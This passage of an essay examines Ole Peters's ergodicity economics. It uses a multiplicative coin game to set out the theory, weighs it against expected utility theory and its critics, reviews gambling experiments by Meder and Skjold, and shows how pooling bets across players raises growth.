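| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | about 1 in 7,000 |

A few very lucky players keep the mean high. If a million people play 100 rounds, we can expect about 16 of them to win 71 or more, and those 16 account for more than half of the group's expected wealth. Over 1,000 rounds, the histories that contribute most to the mean have about 714 heads, and almost certainly none of a million players would get that many. So the average wealth of even a very large group eventually falls far behind 5% growth.

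The player does badly because she has to stake everything. If she staked a quarter of her wealth, the fraction the Kelly rule gives for these terms, her wealth would typically grow by 0.6% a round.

### Growth in place of utility

Peters starts with choices that involve no luck. Someone offered one job at $12,000 a year and another at $2,000 a month compares the rates of pay, not the sizes of the payments, and someone choosing between savings accounts compares their percentage growth. More generally, Peters looks for a function v of wealth that rises at a constant rate when there is no luck. Once luck is added, Peters tells the agent to maximise the average rate of change of v.

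The variable v is wealth itself if gains and losses are fixed sums, and the logarithm of wealth if they are proportional to wealth. The changes in v are ergodic, so their expected value matches one agent's average over time. In Peters's game the expected change in the logarithm is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053, so the agent should refuse to play.

Peters acknowledges that an expected-utility maximiser with utility v would make the same calculation, but he interprets it differently, writing that "perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are." On his account, a person who looks cautious may simply face bets that compound, and would be risk-neutral if her gains and losses were fixed sums.

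Peters's approach is hard to apply to a single bet, because the bet has no time average until someone specifies what follows it. If Samuelson's colleague would keep tossing for the same stakes, Peters's rule makes him risk-neutral, so he should take the coin bet. If he would stake a share of his wealth each time, he should maximize the expected logarithm of his wealth. If he is offered only one toss, he cannot tell from the rule alone which case applies.

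### Whether expected utility assumes ergodicity

Peters's main objection is that expected utility theory tacitly assumes ergodicity. An agent gets only one of a gamble's possible results, and Peters thinks the average of those results would matter to her only if she could share winnings with copies of herself in "parallel universes".

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory makes no assumption about processes over time. It ranks probability distributions, including those an agent faces only once, and nobody has to receive the expected utility itself. They are right about this, since none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms refers to time or to a group.

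Peters and Alexander Adamou put the charge another way in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018). If a player's utility is proportional to her wealth, her expected utility in the coin game grows by 5% a round, while the utility she experiences almost certainly shrinks by about 5%. Peters and Hulme returned to the theme in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility* (May 2025). The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that this player is betting on a tiny chance of enormous wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility refuses the game. A commenter on the forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* likewise argues that such arguments count only against risk-neutral utility.

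Another forum post, *On The Independence Axiom*, recommends replacing expected utility with Peters's approach, which it says drops the independence axiom. But an agent who faces only compounding bets and maximises growth is maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth, so she satisfies independence. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, is more careful and works out which axioms an agent's preferences must obey if she maximises time-average growth, so that the two theories can at least be compared on equal terms.

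### Faster growth that nobody would choose

Doctor and colleagues also argue against using growth as a standard for choosing. They imagine someone with $10,000 who must pick one of two processes and keep it for three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, so she is certain to finish with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 with probability 99.99%, and otherwise multiplies it by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which leaves her with practically nothing. With B, she has a 99.97% chance of finishing with $10 million.

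Almost everyone would choose B, but A has the higher growth rate. Measured in powers of ten, A's average growth is −3 a round, while B's is

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 ≈ −19.

Peters could reply that B leads to ruin in the long run, but she faces only three rounds, and B is more likely than not to avoid disaster for nearly 7,000. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), which simulates agents with different attitudes to risk, acknowledges the general problem that the growth-maximising agent is sure to overtake the others eventually but may take far longer to do so than the game lasts.

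An agent with logarithmic utility would also have to choose A, so the example is a problem for her as well as for Peters. But an expected-utility maximiser can avoid this by adopting a utility function that is bounded below. Peters's agent cannot, because the way her wealth grows determines the function. This objection seems to be the most damaging one.

### How much uncertainty the long run removes

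*The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) describes Peters's programme as traditional growth optimisation with a new "metaphysical justification". Ford and Kay argue that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Peters and colleagues (2023) replied in the same journal that this criticism rests on a misunderstanding. They took Ford and Kay to think that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty is left, and replied that the uncertainty is in fact large. Ford and Kay answered in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024) that Hulme, Peters and colleagues had misread their paper and that their criticism still stood.

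In Peters's game, both sides could have a point about uncertainty. The standard deviation of a player's average growth in the logarithm of wealth is 4.6 percentage points a round after 100 rounds and 0.46 points after 10,000, so her growth rate becomes nearly certain. But her wealth becomes less certain, since one standard deviation of luck changes it by a factor of about 100 after 100 rounds and nearly 10²⁰ after 10,000.

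An agent who cares only about her growth rate can ignore that spread, but if she cares about how much money she ends up with, she needs some way to weigh the possible amounts. Ford and Kay therefore seem right that the mathematics of growth cannot determine what she should want. Samuelson had made much the same objection to the Kelly rule.

### Testing the theory

An example in Toda's (2023) *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* undermines his complaint that Peters's programme has produced no falsifiable implications. An investor divides her money between a safe asset with return r and a stock fund with expected return μ and volatility σ. She maximises growth by putting a share (μ − r)/σ² into stocks. If she instead has constant relative risk aversion γ, her best share is (μ − r)/(γσ²). If stocks return 7% with a volatility of 20% and the safe asset returns 2%, the growth-maximiser puts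 125% of her wealth into stocks, borrowing the extra, while an investor with γ = 2 puts in 62.5%. Toda concedes that researchers could in principle check which share people choose.

His argument about what the theory leaves out is stronger. He describes an investor who earns, spends and saves over three stages of life, and asks how much she should consume in each. Spending always reduces wealth, so someone who only wanted her wealth to grow would have no reason to spend anything. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) extends Peters's approach to games between several players, which is a different problem from planning for retirement.

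Experiments have also tested the theory, which critics had called untestable. For *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) recruited 18 people in Copenhagen for two days of gambling and gave each 1,000 kroner (about $155) a day. Participants first watched how each of nine images changed their wealth. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed sums, and on the other they multiplied wealth by factors from roughly a half to two. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, where each gamble gave an even chance of getting either of two images. They did not see the results, and ten of their chosen gambles, picked at random, counted towards their pay.

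Meder and colleagues summarised each person's choices with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The coefficient was higher on the multiplicative day for all 18 participants.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan, 58 participants and 160 choices in each condition. This time, participants saw their wealth change after every choice and were paid in proportion to their final wealth. The coefficient again rose for every participant.

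| | Participants | Fixed sums | Proportional changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from growth maximisation | | 0 | 1 |
| Meder and colleagues | 18 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Skjold and colleagues | 58 | 0.10 | 1.06 |

These results are very close to the prediction, but Peters and Hulme co-wrote the replication, so it is not independent. People who were more cautious in one condition also tended to be more cautious in the other, so personality still mattered. A separate experiment, reported in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022), gives weaker support. According to Skjold and colleagues, it found more risk aversion with proportional changes only when people had to choose quickly.

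In the first experiment, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in only 25 of the 312 choices. On the multiplicative day, participants took the logarithmic option in 72% of these choices, as predicted. On the additive day, they were predicted to usually reject it, but they took it 49% of the time.

Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of this experiment, object that participants received only a final payment. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore judge each gamble by its effect on that payment rather than in isolation. They also suggest that proportional changes are harder to work out, which could make people more cautious.

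The limits on pay are another possible cause. Meder and colleagues paid between 0 and 2,000 kroner for each day. If participants knew this, the upper limit gave them a reason for caution and the lower limit a reason to take risks. They could hit either limit when gambles added or subtracted fixed sums, but gambles that multiplied their wealth could never take them below zero, so only the reason for caution remained. The limits are less likely to explain the replication's results, because its maximum payment was ten times the average.

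A bigger question is whether the participants were maximising the growth of their money in the game or of their total wealth. Peters describes a choice between an even chance of gaining 100% or losing 70%, and an even chance of gaining 30% or losing 20%. The second gives faster growth within the game. But for someone with $10,000 in savings and $155 in the game, the first makes her total wealth grow faster, because a loss of $108 hardly affects it. Participants who behaved as if they had logarithmic utility were apparently treating the game's money as all they had. Meder and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to wealth within the game.

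Skjold and colleagues compared growth maximisation with a version of expected utility theory in which a person's attitude to money in the game never changes. The results are strong evidence against that version, but they do not refute the theory that people maximise the expected utility of what they finally take home. Doctor and colleagues point out that economists already knew of many choices that violate expected utility theory.

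### Playing several games at once

Peters accepts that the expected value describes a group that pools and shares its results. The same mathematics applies to one player who can take several bets at once. Suppose she divides her wealth equally among k independent copies of the coin game, adds up the results after each round, and divides the total equally again. If j of the coins land heads, her wealth changes by a factor of

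0.6 + 0.9 × j/k.

With two copies, she has a one in four chance of two heads, which multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and a one in four chance of two tails, which multiplies it by 0.6. Otherwise one copy wins and the other loses, and she gains 5%. Four typical rounds therefore multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 0.6, or about 0.992, a loss of only 0.2% a round.

| Copies played at once | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
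|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | 0.005 |
| 2 | −0.2% | 0.82 |
| 3 | +1.6% | 4.8 |
| 5 | +3.0% | 19 |
| 10 | +4.0% | 51 |
| No limit | +5.0% | 131.5 |

So an agent who wants her wealth to grow should refuse one or two copies of the bet but accept three or more, while a risk-neutral agent accepts any number. Extra copies help the first agent because she plays them together. If five of ten tosses land heads, she finishes with 0.59 times her starting wealth if she stakes everything on each toss in turn, but 1.05 times if she spreads her wealth evenly over all ten at once.

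*An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) derives a general result for how pooling affects growth when wealth fluctuates continuously. If mean wealth grows at rate μ with volatility σ, one agent's time-average growth rate is μ − σ²/2. When N agents repeatedly pool their wealth and share it equally, the rate becomes μ − σ²/(2N), which approaches the group average, μ, as N grows. A group that pools its money can therefore accept a bet that each member should refuse alone.

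Even a partner with a worse bet can help. Suppose one player has Peters's game, and the other gains or loses 40% with equal probability, so his expected gain is zero. If they pool their wealth after every round, it typically falls by 2.2% a round, whereas the first player would typically lose 5.1% a round on her own.

Correlation between copies limits the benefit of pooling. Suppose that in a fraction r of the rounds a single toss decides the result for every copy, and in the other rounds each copy has its own toss. The correlation between any two copies is then r. If r is 0.2, even an enormous pool grows by only 2.9% a round. If r is 0.5, it shrinks by 0.2% a round, the same rate as a pool of two independent copies. If r is 1, pooling has no benefit.

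The members must also keep sharing. If ten people play separately and keep their own winnings, their expected mean wealth still grows by 5% a round, but each typically loses 5.1%. Similarly, if one player divides her wealth equally among ten games at the start and never rebalances, her total will eventually shrink by 5.1% a round.

Sharing gives lucky members a reason to leave the pool. Suppose ten people each start with $100 and five of them win the first round. A winner has $150 before sharing and $105 afterwards. If she leaves with her $150, the other nine share what remains and have $100 each. If she then plays alone, she will typically fall behind them after about five rounds. If she stops playing, they will typically need about 11 rounds to catch up with her. A winner who needs the money before then does better by leaving, so the pool may need a binding agreement before the first coin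 toss.
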